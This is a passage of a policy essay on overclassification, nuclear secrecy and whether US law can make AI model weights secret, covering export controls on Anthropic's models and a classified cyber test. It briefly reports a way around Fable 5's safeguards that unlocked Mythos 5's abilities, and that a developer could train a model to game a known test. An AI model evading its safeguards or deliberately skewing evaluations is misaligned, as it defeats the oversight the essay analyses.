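The figures in this example are assumed. An official must decide whether to classify a memo she has written. If she leaves it unclassified, there is a 2 percent chance that it does harm, in which case society loses 100 units and she receives a personal penalty of 100. Classifying the memo removes that risk. She then loses only 0.1, from the trouble of marking the memo and locking it up, but society loses 5, because the government has to protect the memo and people who could use it cannot read it.

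| Choice | Expected cost to the official | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.1 | 5 |
| Leave unclassified | 2% × 100 = 2 | 2% × 100 = 2 |

She classifies the memo, which spares her an expected loss of 1.9 but leaves society worse off by 3. She would classify any memo whose chance of harm exceeded 0.1 percent, but classification benefits society only when the chance exceeds 5 percent. She therefore needlessly classifies every memo between those two figures, even though she is acting sensibly and breaking no rule she is likely to be held accountable for.

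Harsher penalties for leaks would widen the gap. To get her to leave this memo unclassified, her agency would have to make her penalty for needless classification greater than 2, perhaps by auditing her decisions. But she would be right to classify the memo if it described a weapon and disclosure would do society 10,000 in harm. The expected harm from leaving it unclassified would then be 200, far more than the 5 in harm from secrecy.

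Secrecy by default changes the official's incentives. Suppose the law already makes the memo secret, and the work of reviewing it for release would leave her worse off by 1. Releasing it would leave her worse off by 3, including the expected penalty, while ignoring it would leave her no worse off. Release would still be better for society, which would be worse off by 3 if she released the memo and by 5 if it stayed secret.

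If the agency promises never to punish honest mistakes, the official in the ordinary system will leave the memo unclassified, because doing so no longer risks punishment and classifying it still carries a burden of 0.1. Under secrecy by default, the memo stays secret because releasing it still takes work and nobody rewards her for it. Reassuring officials can therefore correct the ordinary system, but under secrecy by default someone must also have a reason to review memos.

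### Copied decisions and shared vetoes

Even an official with no fear of punishment may have to repeat someone else's overcautious decision. In the mid-1990s the Energy Department had more than 50 classification guides at headquarters and about 800 at its laboratories and plants. When the department changed its policy, employees kept marking documents the old way until someone rewrote the guide they used. The department also stamped whole documents at the level of their most sensitive item, without showing which paragraphs were secret, so anyone who later quoted from them could not easily tell which paragraphs were harmless.

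Declassifying a fact may release few documents because, as the Department of Energy's *Drawing Back the Curtain of Secrecy* (1999) explains, a document that contains the fact usually contains other secrets too. For most of its history, the department announced declassifications mainly to the classification officers who needed to know, and the news seldom reached the public.

Delays grow when several agencies have an interest in the same document. If three agencies must consent to its release, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of agreeing, all three will agree only about 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The Energy and Defense departments must both consent to the release of Formerly Restricted Data, the category for nuclear information of mainly military use. The Federation of American Scientists told the Public Interest Declassification Board that when records mix this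 category with other categories, processing them "all but grinds to a halt".

*How Many and Where Were the Nukes?* (Burr, 2006) describes a Top Secret memo from 1967 in which a State Department official compared American and Soviet nuclear forces. The Soviet figures came from secret intelligence, but the Pentagon had published the American ones. When a presidential library released the memo in 2004, after the National Security Archive had waited seven years for it, reviewers had blacked out more of the American figures than the Soviet ones.

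Agencies also have little money for releasing information. Relyea reports that Congress's auditors could identify only $6 million spent on declassification in 1992, out of more than $350 million in costs directly tied to classified information. According to the Openness Advisory Panel, classification reviews at the Energy Department had no clear budget of their own and counted as overhead on other programs, so a laboratory manager who paid for more reviews had less to spend on research.

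### What the National Academies recommended

The National Academy of Sciences convened a committee on these problems at the request of Hazel O'Leary, Bill Clinton's secretary of energy. The committee's report, *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (National Research Council, 1995), criticized the presumption that nuclear information is born classified. Many people believed that the department had used this presumption with little thought for the harm secrecy did to health, safety, science and democratic debate. The Atomic Energy Act allows the release of data that pose no "undue risk", but during the Cold War officials treated even the most remote threat as an undue risk.

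The committee recommended shifting the burden of proof, so that the department would presume information was unclassified unless officials could identify how its release might damage national security or show that the drawbacks of release outweighed the benefits. The department could do this in its own reviews without waiting for Congress to amend the Act.

The committee also told the department to build "high fences around narrow areas", meaning it should guard a few sharply defined subjects very strictly and reduce or end secrecy around the rest. This is good advice where officials know which details are dangerous, as they largely do for warhead designs. It is harder to follow in a new field, where nobody can yet say which details those are.

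The committee was more cautious about leaked secrets. It did not think publication should automatically end secrecy, because some contemporaries argued that official confirmation could help less skilled weapon builders who could not tell on their own whether the leaked information was correct.

Several recommendations in the last chapter of the National Academies' review, *Summary of Recommendations*, dealt directly with incentives. The department would judge employees and contractors partly on their openness, and its declassification office would treat public access as a primary duty. Officials would have to give a substantive reason each time they decided to keep a subject secret. In the illustration, these measures would give the official something to gain from releasing the memo.

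The department followed part of this advice. In 1997 it issued the regulation the committee had asked for, Part 1045, which softened the born-secret rule but could not repeal it.

### The openness program of the 1990s

O'Leary had started releasing nuclear information before the committee met. In December 1993 she revealed that the government had kept a fifth of its nuclear tests secret, including some that released radiation, and disclosed how much plutonium it had produced. The department published the remaining dates and explosive yields of its tests in 1994. Russia published a similar list in 1996, and its minister of atomic energy cited the American one in the foreword.

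In 1995 the Department of Energy began its first full review of nuclear secrets since 1946. The *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) concluded that the born-classified rule "leads to an environment fostering overclassification". The reviewers were mostly experts from the weapons complex and the Pentagon, and the Openness Advisory Panel remarked that one might have expected them to resist change.

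They proposed changing the Act's definition of Restricted Data from "all data concerning" nuclear weapons and materials to "all data designated by the Secretary of Energy concerning" them. This would have ended born secrecy, because nothing would have become Restricted Data without a decision. The advisory panel also wanted the law to require such a decision. Congress did not change the definition.

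The reviewers also wanted the government to be able to reclassify nuclear information, arguing that officials were too timid about releasing anything they could not make secret again. This power might have encouraged more releases and let the government classify later discoveries in fields it had already opened. It would have done little to protect facts that foreign governments had already copied.

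The review's proposals for releasing information were much more successful than its proposals for new laws. According to the Department of Energy's *Annual Report on the Restricted Data Program* (2001), the department was tracking 72 release proposals at the end of 2000. It had fully carried out 45 and approved another 18, for which it was still revising the guides. It was discussing five with other agencies and had dropped four. By the department's count, it had approved nearly nine tenths of the proposals within four years of the review's report. The total depends on how one divides the subjects, since the review group had listed 62 topics and the advisory panel counted more than 100 technical areas.

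The department had less success in tightening protection for the 137 topics that the reviewers had said needed it. One option was to upgrade the topics to Top Secret, but a second group of agencies decided that the security benefit did not justify the expense. It instead recommended stricter need-to-know rules for a small part of the information.

In fiscal year 2000 the department declassified, or confirmed as unclassified, nearly 1.8 million pages and classified an estimated 600,000 new ones. For the seventh year in a row, the first figure exceeded the second. The comparison somewhat overstates the department's progress, because some of the 1.8 million pages had never been secret.

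O'Leary could move quickly partly because the Act gives the secretary unusual control over Restricted Data. The National Research Council pointed out that she did not need to negotiate every change with other agencies. That control also made progress depend on who was secretary. By 1997 Congress had already cut the program's funding, and the advisory panel warned that its achievements would be "transitory" unless the department's culture changed.

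### Automatic declassification and its nuclear exception

Clinton's 1995 order on classification addressed inaction by setting a date on which historically valuable records more than 25 years old would become public unless an agency claimed an exemption. The Information Security Oversight Office said this "reverses the resource burden". Agencies now had to spend money to keep old records secret, as they previously had to do to release them.

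The reform led agencies to declassify 196 million pages in fiscal year 1996 and 204 million in 1997, totals the office called unprecedented. The Moynihan Commission estimated that the government held more than 1.5 billion pages of classified records over 25 years old. No other reform discussed here has a measured result on this scale. But this one applied only to old records, so it did not stop officials from classifying too much, and a document that never needed secrecy could still stay closed for 25 years.

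Clinton's 25-year rule for automatic declassification could also easily have been reversed. Ronald Reagan's 1982 order had abolished earlier arrangements for automatic declassification. Clinton's first draft met strong opposition from defense and intelligence officials, and reaching a compromise he could sign took almost a year and a half. His successors have kept the rule.

Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data were exempt, so the Energy Department had to read its own old files to make sure no nuclear secrets were released with the rest. In fiscal year 2000 it reviewed more than 660,000 pages for this purpose. About 89 percent were releasable, and less than 1 percent contained either kind of nuclear data.

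### What the Kyl-Lott reviews found

Other agencies also held nuclear secrets and were releasing old records in bulk. The Department of Energy later found that agencies had wrongly released several series of files containing nuclear data before October 1998.

That month Congress stepped in with the *Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1999* (1998), which required agencies to check old records page by page for nuclear data, unless a record was "highly unlikely" to contain any. The act also suspended bulk declassification until 60 days after the Energy Department submitted a plan. The legislators wrote that they did not intend to slow down "much needed efforts" to reduce the number of secrets, but requiring agencies to read every page was almost certain to do so.

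A second law in 1999 extended the checks to records that were already public. People generally call these provisions the Kyl-Lott amendment, after Senators Jon Kyl and Trent Lott. Burr obtained the department's figures for its checks up to 2006, and Aftergood (2006) also reported them in *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info*.

| Measure | Result by 2006 |
|---|---|
| Pages reviewed | About 204 million |
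| Documents containing nuclear secrets | 2,766 |
| Pages withdrawn from the public | 6,640 |
| Cost of the reviews | Nearly $22 million |
| Cost per document found | Almost $8,000 |
| Cost per page withdrawn | About $3,300 |

The department withdrew about one page in 31,000. Dividing the cost by the pages reviewed gives about 11 cents a page, slightly more than Burr's figure of 9 cents.

Early reviews did find sensitive details in some of these pages: the weight of a nuclear device, the material used in a bomb's tamper (the heavy layer around its core), and how closely together parts of a weapon had to detonate. Burr accepted that the department had reason to retrieve such information, but doubted that a foreign government would have found it among so many pages.

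Most of the withdrawn pages, however, contained only Formerly Restricted Data, such as how many weapons the United States had once kept at foreign bases. In one later report, the Department of Energy counted 339 pages of Restricted Data and 854 of Formerly Restricted Data among about 4 million pages. Since less than half of the 6,640 pages held Restricted Data, the government spent more than $6,600 for each page of Restricted Data it withdrew. The $22 million was well spent if one of those pages would have saved a hostile government months of work, but not if they mostly repeated what was already in books. Outsiders cannot judge because the pages are secret again.

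The $22 million also excludes the time other agencies spent checking their own records and the harm from delaying the release of harmless files. The page-by-page requirement outlasted the political quarrel that produced it, and PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes federal statutes, still listed it in 2026.

During the same years, Pentagon reviewers began removing from old documents the number of Cold War missiles the United States had deployed. Several secretaries of defense had announced at the time that it had deployed 1,000 Minuteman and 54 Titan II missiles. Reviewers even blacked out charts from a public 1971 report to Congress. They did this under the ordinary classification order, and the Kyl-Lott amendment did not require it. The Pentagon restored the charts in September 2006 after an appeal and newspaper coverage. Burr had warned a month earlier that the problem would continue as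 long as nothing discouraged reviewers from classifying improperly.

Formerly Restricted Data has also survived, although the National Research Council and the department's own reviewers wanted to abolish it. The department's director of classification later argued for keeping it because dividing the information between the other categories would be costly, Congress was unlikely to change the law, and nuclear data had turned up in released files at the National Archives. The last reason is a weak defense of the category, since much of what reviewers were withdrawing from those files was secret only because it was Formerly Restricted Data.

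### Reforms since 2010

The 2009 order required every agency with a large classification program to review its guides by July 2012, and again about every five years. Among the results, according to the National Coalition for History, an association of historical groups, the Navy built a system for finding contradictions between its many guides, and the Justice Department wrote five new ones. Better guides can prevent mistakes, but they also give more people instructions on what to mark as secret, so the number of guides is weak evidence of whether overclassification fell.

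Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in October 2010. It required more training, ordered inspectors general to evaluate their agencies' classification practices twice by 2016, and let agencies consider accurate classification when they awarded cash bonuses. The bonuses were a sensible response to the incentive problem, but they were optional, and the law created no penalty for needless secrecy.

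The evidence of the law's effects is thin. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2013 that an audit had found incorrectly marked documents but not widespread misclassification. Amey reported that by 2015 fewer officials had original classification authority, derivative decisions had fallen and declassification had risen, but original decisions had increased. These changes cannot be credited to the law alone, because the 2009 order took effect at about the same time and the agencies' counts were unreliable.

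In 2015 agencies decided 814 formal challenges to classification decisions and overturned 411 of them, wholly or partly. Amey suggested that this rate of about 50 percent might roughly indicate how much the government overclassifies, but it is too high for that purpose because people tend to challenge the decisions that look wrong. Agencies do often reverse themselves when challenged, but people challenge very few of the tens of millions of classification decisions made each year.

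In May 2023, after classified papers turned up at the homes of Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Mike Pence, senators from both parties introduced bills to reform classification. One would have charged agencies according to how much they classified and spent the money on declassification. The charge would have made agencies bear some of the burden that their secrecy places on everyone else. It would have worked imperfectly, because agencies would have paid the same for necessary secrets as for needless ones. Congress did not adopt it.

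Trump took a more selective approach. In January 2025 he ordered the release of the remaining records on the assassinations of John F. Kennedy, Robert F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King, and that March the National Archives published more than 60,000 pages on the John F. Kennedy assassination. A determined president can evidently open files that agencies have withheld for sixty years. Because the release was rushed, the pages included the Social Security numbers of living people. The order did not change the rules for any other records.

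The newest proposals rely on software. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reported in October 2026 that Steve Feinberg, the deputy head of the Pentagon, had issued a memo on an AI classification pilot. Software could weaken the incentive to overclassify if officials could cite its recommendation when a release went wrong. But a program trained on officials' past markings would reproduce their excessive caution, and officials who expected to be blamed anyway would have little reason to overrule it in favor of release.

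## Can current US law make AI model weights secret?

Current US law can make only some model weights secret. The government can classify the weights of a model that it owns or that was trained on its classified information, and it can probably require a license before a company sends weights to foreigners. The Atomic Energy Act might make weights secret if they contain nuclear weapons information, but that theory is untested. No law clearly lets officials classify the weights of a commercial model just because the model is powerful.

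### Could weights be born secret?

Zhang and Henderson, two researchers at Princeton University, argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the Atomic Energy Act may already apply to AI models. If the public could extract nuclear weapons information from a model's weights, the weights, or perhaps only those that encode the information, may be secret as soon as training puts it there. They suggest that only the dangerous outputs might be secret if the developer can keep the model from revealing the information. An open-weight model would carry more legal risk than a closed one, because developers can hardly filter a model that anyone can download and alter.

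Zhang and Henderson draw on the *Progressive* case, in which a magazine article combined scattered public facts. A model can do the same, and they see "a high chance" of liability even if everything it drew on was public.

Their distinction between open and closed models is hard to reconcile with the text of the Act. A bomb design is Restricted Data even in a locked safe, so a file of weights that contains one should be secret even on a company's own server, whether or not a filter keeps the design from customers. The distinction better explains who breaks the law. A developer that posts the weights online communicates whatever is in them, while one that runs a well-filtered service may never communicate the secret to anybody.

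A model also probably could not be partly secret, because nobody can reliably identify which of its numbers hold nuclear knowledge. In practice, a reviewer would have to treat the whole file as secret or none of it.

Read literally, the Act could cover many models. Nuclear secrets stay legally secret even after they leak, so a model trained on much of the internet may have absorbed some without its developer noticing. Zhang and Henderson accept that some models may already have been born secret. But under Part 1045, the secretary of energy or the deputy secretary would have to make a written decision about a particular private model before the department treated it as secret.

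The Act also covers only nuclear information, so it does not apply to a model that can break into computers or help someone grow a dangerous virus, however much harm the model could do.

### What would the developer have to know?

The Act's disclosure offenses require at least "reason to believe" that the data will harm the United States or help a foreign nation, so a developer that has no idea its model contains a weapon design seems safe from prosecution under them.

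Zhang and Henderson think this protection is weak. Robert Warren, the judge in the *Progressive* case, did not closely examine what the editors had believed beforehand. In their reading, he assumed the editors had "reason to believe" once he had found the article dangerous. A court could make the same assumption about a developer, especially one that had issued its own warnings. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that AI was "substantially closer" to posing real risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

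Neither point would help a prosecutor much. Warren issued only a preliminary injunction, and nobody stood trial. A company's warnings about AI models in general don't show that it knows a particular file contains a workable bomb design.

The developer's own tests would be better evidence. If its staff had coaxed a plausible weapon design out of a model and the company then posted the weights anyway, it could hardly claim it didn't know. This gives developers a bad incentive to avoid testing their models for nuclear knowledge, since the results could be used against them in court. Even a conscientious company may not be able to interpret its results, because employees without clearances don't know which designs are correct. Government experts do, but they would reveal the secret by confirming that an answer is right, as their affidavits did in the *Progressive* case.

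The government would probably find an injunction easier to get than a conviction. Zhang and Henderson point out that the secretary of energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine a suspect model's outputs, and that the attorney general could ask a court to block the model's release. The attorney general would have to act before the developer posted the weights, because an injunction would be useless afterward, as the one against *The Progressive* became when another newspaper printed the secret.

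Some developers have avoided the problem by working privately with the government. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a filter to distinguish dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It developed the filter with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear warheads. Zhang and Henderson think such "backchannel conversations" may work for a handful of large companies but not for the smaller ones whose models will reach the same level later. They want the government to publish clear thresholds and explain how developers should test for nuclear secrets.

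They also want the tests to cover AI systems that can do research on their own. Such a system might search the literature, run calculations, and reconstruct a secret that was never in its weights. On the government's reading of the Act, the result would be secret as soon as the system wrote it down, but the weights would contain nothing to classify.

### Models the government owns or trains on secrets

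Ordinary classification has the clearest legal basis but covers the fewest models. Weights that a military laboratory trains for its own use belong to the government, so they qualify under the 2009 executive order on classification if an official can identify the damage disclosure would do.

Models trained on classified documents are an even stronger case. In 2026 the Pentagon planned to have AI models trained on classified data. Suppose a company gives the Army a copy of its commercial model, and a contractor trains the copy further on Secret maintenance reports. Users might be able to recover sentences from the reports by using the new model, so officials have good reason to classify its weights. The company can keep selling access to its original model, which has not changed. But it could not use the improved weights in its commercial product, because they might contain the secrets.

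The 2009 order has no special rule for marking weights. If officials decide that training a model on a document counts as repeating it under the derivative classification rules, one Top Secret report among a million ordinary ones could make the entire weights file Top Secret for as long as that report stays secret. Officials could argue that a model doesn't repeat the report if it learned only vocabulary from it, but they have no reliable way to check what the model learned, and an official worried about blame would choose the higher marking.

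None of this applies to a model that a company trains with its own money on public text. Buying access to the model does not make the government its owner. An agency could gain control over the weights through a contract, much as the Atomic Energy Commission bound private companies in the 1950s. An AI company might accept similar terms for a large military contract, but it would probably insist on excluding its commercial models.

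### Export controls on weights

Export controls restrict what Americans may send abroad or show to foreigners. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department controls exports of goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States can also require a license, because it can count as an export to the employee's home country, known as a "deemed export."

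In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export controls to the weights of the most advanced models. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and did not cover published weights. In May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule. If the rule was never formally repealed, a later administration could enforce it without writing a new one.

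A rule of this kind would have forbidden the disclosures that worry officials most, those to foreign governments and companies. It would not have made weights secret in the ordinary sense, because any American with the owner's permission could have seen them without a clearance.

The export rules have a large gap for open-weight models because they generally exempt published software. A company might need a license to send unpublished weights to a laboratory in France, but not to keep offering weights it has already published to anyone in the world. In the 1990s, the government closed a similar gap for encryption software by treating an internet posting as an export if foreigners could access it. It could try the same with weights, but the encryption rules showed that requiring a license to post something online closely resembles requiring a license to publish it.

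### The order that shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to export two of its models. Mythos 5 was the company's most advanced model and very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for public use. The requirement covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

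According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned off both models for everyone.

Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported for CNN that the government had acted after Amazon found what officials considered a way around Fable's safeguards that would have given users Mythos's abilities. Anthropic called the methods "simple" and said other public models had similar weaknesses.

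The government eased the controls in stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own, from the requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, after eighteen days, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. In return, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the company agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for future models.

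Lutnick used a procedure that lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a license. Just Security notes that the department had used it fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This time he cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

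The second authority fits poorly because the letter covered people from every foreign country and did not say which military intelligence use it was meant to prevent. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but found no precedent for using that worry to justify a worldwide requirement.

The larger difficulty is that most users of Mythos and Fable received only answers to their questions, never the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the journal's blog, calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it reveals nothing about the technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the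 internet was not an export. Members of Congress had proposed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests they did not think it already had that power.

Commerce could answer by pointing to distillation, which means asking a model a very large number of questions and training another model on the replies. A rival can acquire some of the model's abilities this way without having its weights, and Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing so. If repeated access can transfer much of a model's value, the department has a reason to control that access. The essay replies that a determined engineer can also work backward from a finished program to something like the original code, yet the rules on deemed exports don't count showing the finished program to a foreigner as a release.

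None of these objections would help a company that wanted to send the weights themselves abroad. According to the essay, access to weights is probably a release of technology. So the June order had a stronger legal basis when applied to employees and partners who could handle the files than when applied to ordinary customers.

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The company argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that the model might count as informational material, which Congress has exempted from some sanctions. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

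This kind of order can make a company withdraw a model within hours, but it does not classify anything. Anthropic's American engineers could keep working with the weights, and the company needed no clearances or safes. The letter stayed private for four days, until Bloomberg published it.

### Would a new law survive the First Amendment?

Mark and Scher considered in 2025 what would happen if Congress passed a law to restrict the release of AI models or to classify AI research. They concluded that the Constitution probably protects the various parts of AI development differently:

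| What the law would restrict | Does the First Amendment protect it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Probably not | They instruct a machine, and people do not use them to exchange ideas |
| Training algorithms | Probably | People write, read and discuss them |
| Text that a person produces with a model | Probably | It is the person's own speech, and others have a right to hear it |
| AI research | Yes in universities, probably in companies | Courts have long protected academic freedom, but may protect commercial research less |

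If they are right, the government could more easily suppress a finished model than the paper explaining how to build one. That would be awkward for a secrecy law aimed at foreign governments, which have the engineers and computers to build a model from the paper.

Mark and Scher compare weights to the structural plans of a skyscraper, whose elevator shafts and foundations have a practical purpose and express nothing. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, because a language model's practical purpose is to produce language. Their main legal support is a case about encryption software. By their account, a federal appeals court declined to protect object code, the version of a program that a computer runs.

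The Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) was narrower. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had asked permission to publish his encryption method, Snuffle, as a paper, some instructions in English, and source code, the version that programmers write and read. (Mark and Scher mistakenly describe Snuffle as a tool for finding security flaws.) The court held that source code, as cryptographers use it, is a form of expression. It mentioned object code to explain the difference, but Bernstein had not asked to publish any, so the court did not have to decide whether the Constitution protects it.

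Parts of the opinion would help each side in a dispute over weights. The judges valued source code because it is "meant to be read and understood by humans", and people don't learn ideas by reading a model's weights. But the judges rejected the government's argument that code loses its protection because it can make a computer do something. They also paid close attention to how experts in the field communicated, relying on sworn statements from cryptographers. AI researchers could similarly testify that they publish weights so that colleagues can check and extend their findings. A court might find that testimony persuasive for a university's small experimental model, but much less so for a company's commercial one.

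The opinion has little authority because the Ninth Circuit (1999) withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Mark and Scher say only that the government withdrew the case before it could reach the Supreme Court. Other appeals courts have since protected source code while allowing the government to regulate what software does, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question. Mark and Scher's conclusion about weights is a reasonable prediction, but it rests on an analogy that no court they cite has adopted.

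Comparing weights to object code could also make it harder to control their export. If weights resemble object code, they may lose First Amendment protection. But the deemed export rule does not cover object code, so a company could argue that it needs no license to let a foreign engineer in California handle the file. The government would do better to argue that weights are a kind of technology, as the Harvard essay assumes.

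Even if weights are protected speech, Congress could still require a license to release them. The *Bernstein* judges listed three conditions for a licensing scheme: the government must decide within a short, fixed time, courts must be able to review a refusal quickly, and officials must go to court and prove their case. The encryption rules failed because an application could wait indefinitely once officials referred it to the president, and the applicant could not appeal to a court. Lutnick issued his letter under the same body of regulations without stating specific reasons. If a court decided that releasing a model is speech, he would have had trouble defending the letter.

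Mark and Scher think a well-designed licensing law could succeed. They cite a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court let the government ban Americans from teaching terrorist groups even peaceful ways to settle disputes. The Court did not require proof that the groups were about to attack. A government worried that terrorists would use open weights to make biological weapons could make a similar argument about future harm. The comparison is imperfect because that law covered help to particular groups, while a developer who posts weights offers them to everyone.

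### Why classifying research would be harder

A law that classified AI research would be harder to defend, because it would stop people from publishing ideas. Mark and Scher call this a classic prior restraint, subject to the Pentagon Papers test of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. When the government sued *The Progressive*, the destructive power of the hydrogen bomb was well known. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and they doubted that courts would suppress research because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival.

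Prosecuting leakers may force the government to reveal or confirm the secrets it is trying to protect, so officials often prefer to discipline them quietly. When the government arrested Ben-Ami Kadish in 2008 for giving Israel about 150 documents, including Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, it charged him with espionage rather than under the Atomic Energy Act. A law classifying AI research might therefore work mainly by frightening people, as critics said of the Atomic Energy Act.

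Mark and Scher argue that the president could not create a system to classify private AI research, or one to license the release of models in general, without Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required an agency to show clear permission from Congress before regulating a matter of great economic or political importance. No agency has such permission for either system. In 2024 the Court also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law.

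They also reject the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Joe Biden cited in a 2023 executive order on AI that Donald Trump later revoked. The act helps the president secure supplies that the military needs, so it would be odd to use it to make something harder to obtain. Weights are also not scarce, since anyone who has them can copy them.

Congress would also have to let the new agency act quickly. Under the usual procedure, the White House may take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule. The public then normally has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review may take another 90. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time spent writing the rule and answering the comments. Commerce imposed and lifted its controls on Anthropic in less than a tenth of that time. Mark and Scher want Congress to waive much of the usual procedure so that rules can keep up with the technology.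 But outsiders could use the comment period to point out that a rule covers harmless research, and under a secrecy law they would have few later chances to do so.

### A classified test for unclassified models

Trump's June 2, 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes the government's tests of AI models secret but not the models' weights. It instructs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

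The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. Public release could come later than that, though news reports often describe the 30 days as the period before public release. The order requires the government to protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. It does not classify the weights or forbid the developer to publish them.

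The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only what officials can do under the section on AI models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department required a license for two models under a different law.

Officials have a good reason to classify the test itself. Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that foreign hackers who saw it could work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. A developer that saw the questions in advance could also train its model to do well or badly on them.

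Hickok, who runs a research center on AI policy, objects that the secrecy extends to the standard and the results. Employees of the tested companies may not learn the threshold if they lack clearances. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give Congress's auditors a role. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the NSA treats one company more harshly than another, even though its judgment may affect who gets early access to the most capable models. Hickok also cites reports that, days after the order, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments. The center is a civilian office that was already testing models under voluntary agreements.

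The administration finished the framework by early August but did not release it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or say whether one had taken place. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House in a letter to publish the framework, arguing that people have a right to know how the government interprets the law. The White House did not answer CBS's questions.

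The danger from hackers does not explain why the framework is secret. The order calls for a classified benchmark but not a classified framework, and officials could publish the procedure, the deadlines and the developers' rights without revealing any test questions. Developers may also feel less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" implies. In June, at the White House's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government, while saying that this should not become the long-term default. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system. When he wrote on October 13, the administration had not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether participating companies could also share their models with foreign governments.

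## Which lessons from nuclear secrecy and overclassification apply to AI weights?

The warnings about overclassification apply to AI weights better than the successes of nuclear secrecy do. If every model in a category is protected until an official releases it, models will probably accumulate faster than officials can review them, as nuclear documents did. Secrecy would also protect an AI capability for a much shorter time than a nuclear secret, because other developers have been releasing comparable open-weight models within months. The best reason for a strict default is that nobody can recall model weights after they are stolen.

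### Why protect weights by default?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if a model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, publishing its weights would permanently give terrorists that help. It compares such weights to instructions for making biological weapons, which laboratories don't share openly.

This explains why weights need protection. The separate argument for making that protection automatic is that developers learn what a model can do only after training it. If officials had to identify a danger before protecting the weights, the weights might already be on the internet by the time they found one. Energy Department experts gave a similar reason for keeping new nuclear technologies secret until someone understood their uses.

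*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the government ensure security is in place before sufficiently capable models exist, because a theft could badly weaken the government's response to an emergency.

People who agree on this still disagree about how much security is possible. Tschirhart and Stockton (2025), in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, describe five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. They range from level 1, which stops amateur hackers, to level 5, which is meant to stop the world's best espionage agencies. These agencies can have more than 1,000 people and work on a target for years. While their hackers attack the network, other officers may recruit an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery, or study the building's power use for clues about the model. A developer at level 5 would keep the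 weights in a guarded building with no connection to the outside world and check where its computer components came from.

Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, told Tschirhart and Stockton that a "Manhattan Project for AI" would need level 5. Hendrycks and colleagues call security against a superpower "implausible" and would settle for stopping well-funded terrorists and employees who want to leak weights on principle. They write that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a clearance. Excluding them would send talented people abroad.

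Nevo replies that most work at an AI company doesn't require direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would bind only small groups. If he is right, the staffing objection is much weaker. Companies could help settle the question by counting how many employees need that access. But Hendrycks and colleagues also raise a strategic objection, which doesn't depend on the number of employees affected. They think superpowers deter each other from reckless AI projects by being able to sabotage them, so a project that nobody could penetrate might provoke an attack.

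### Security, legal secrecy, or both

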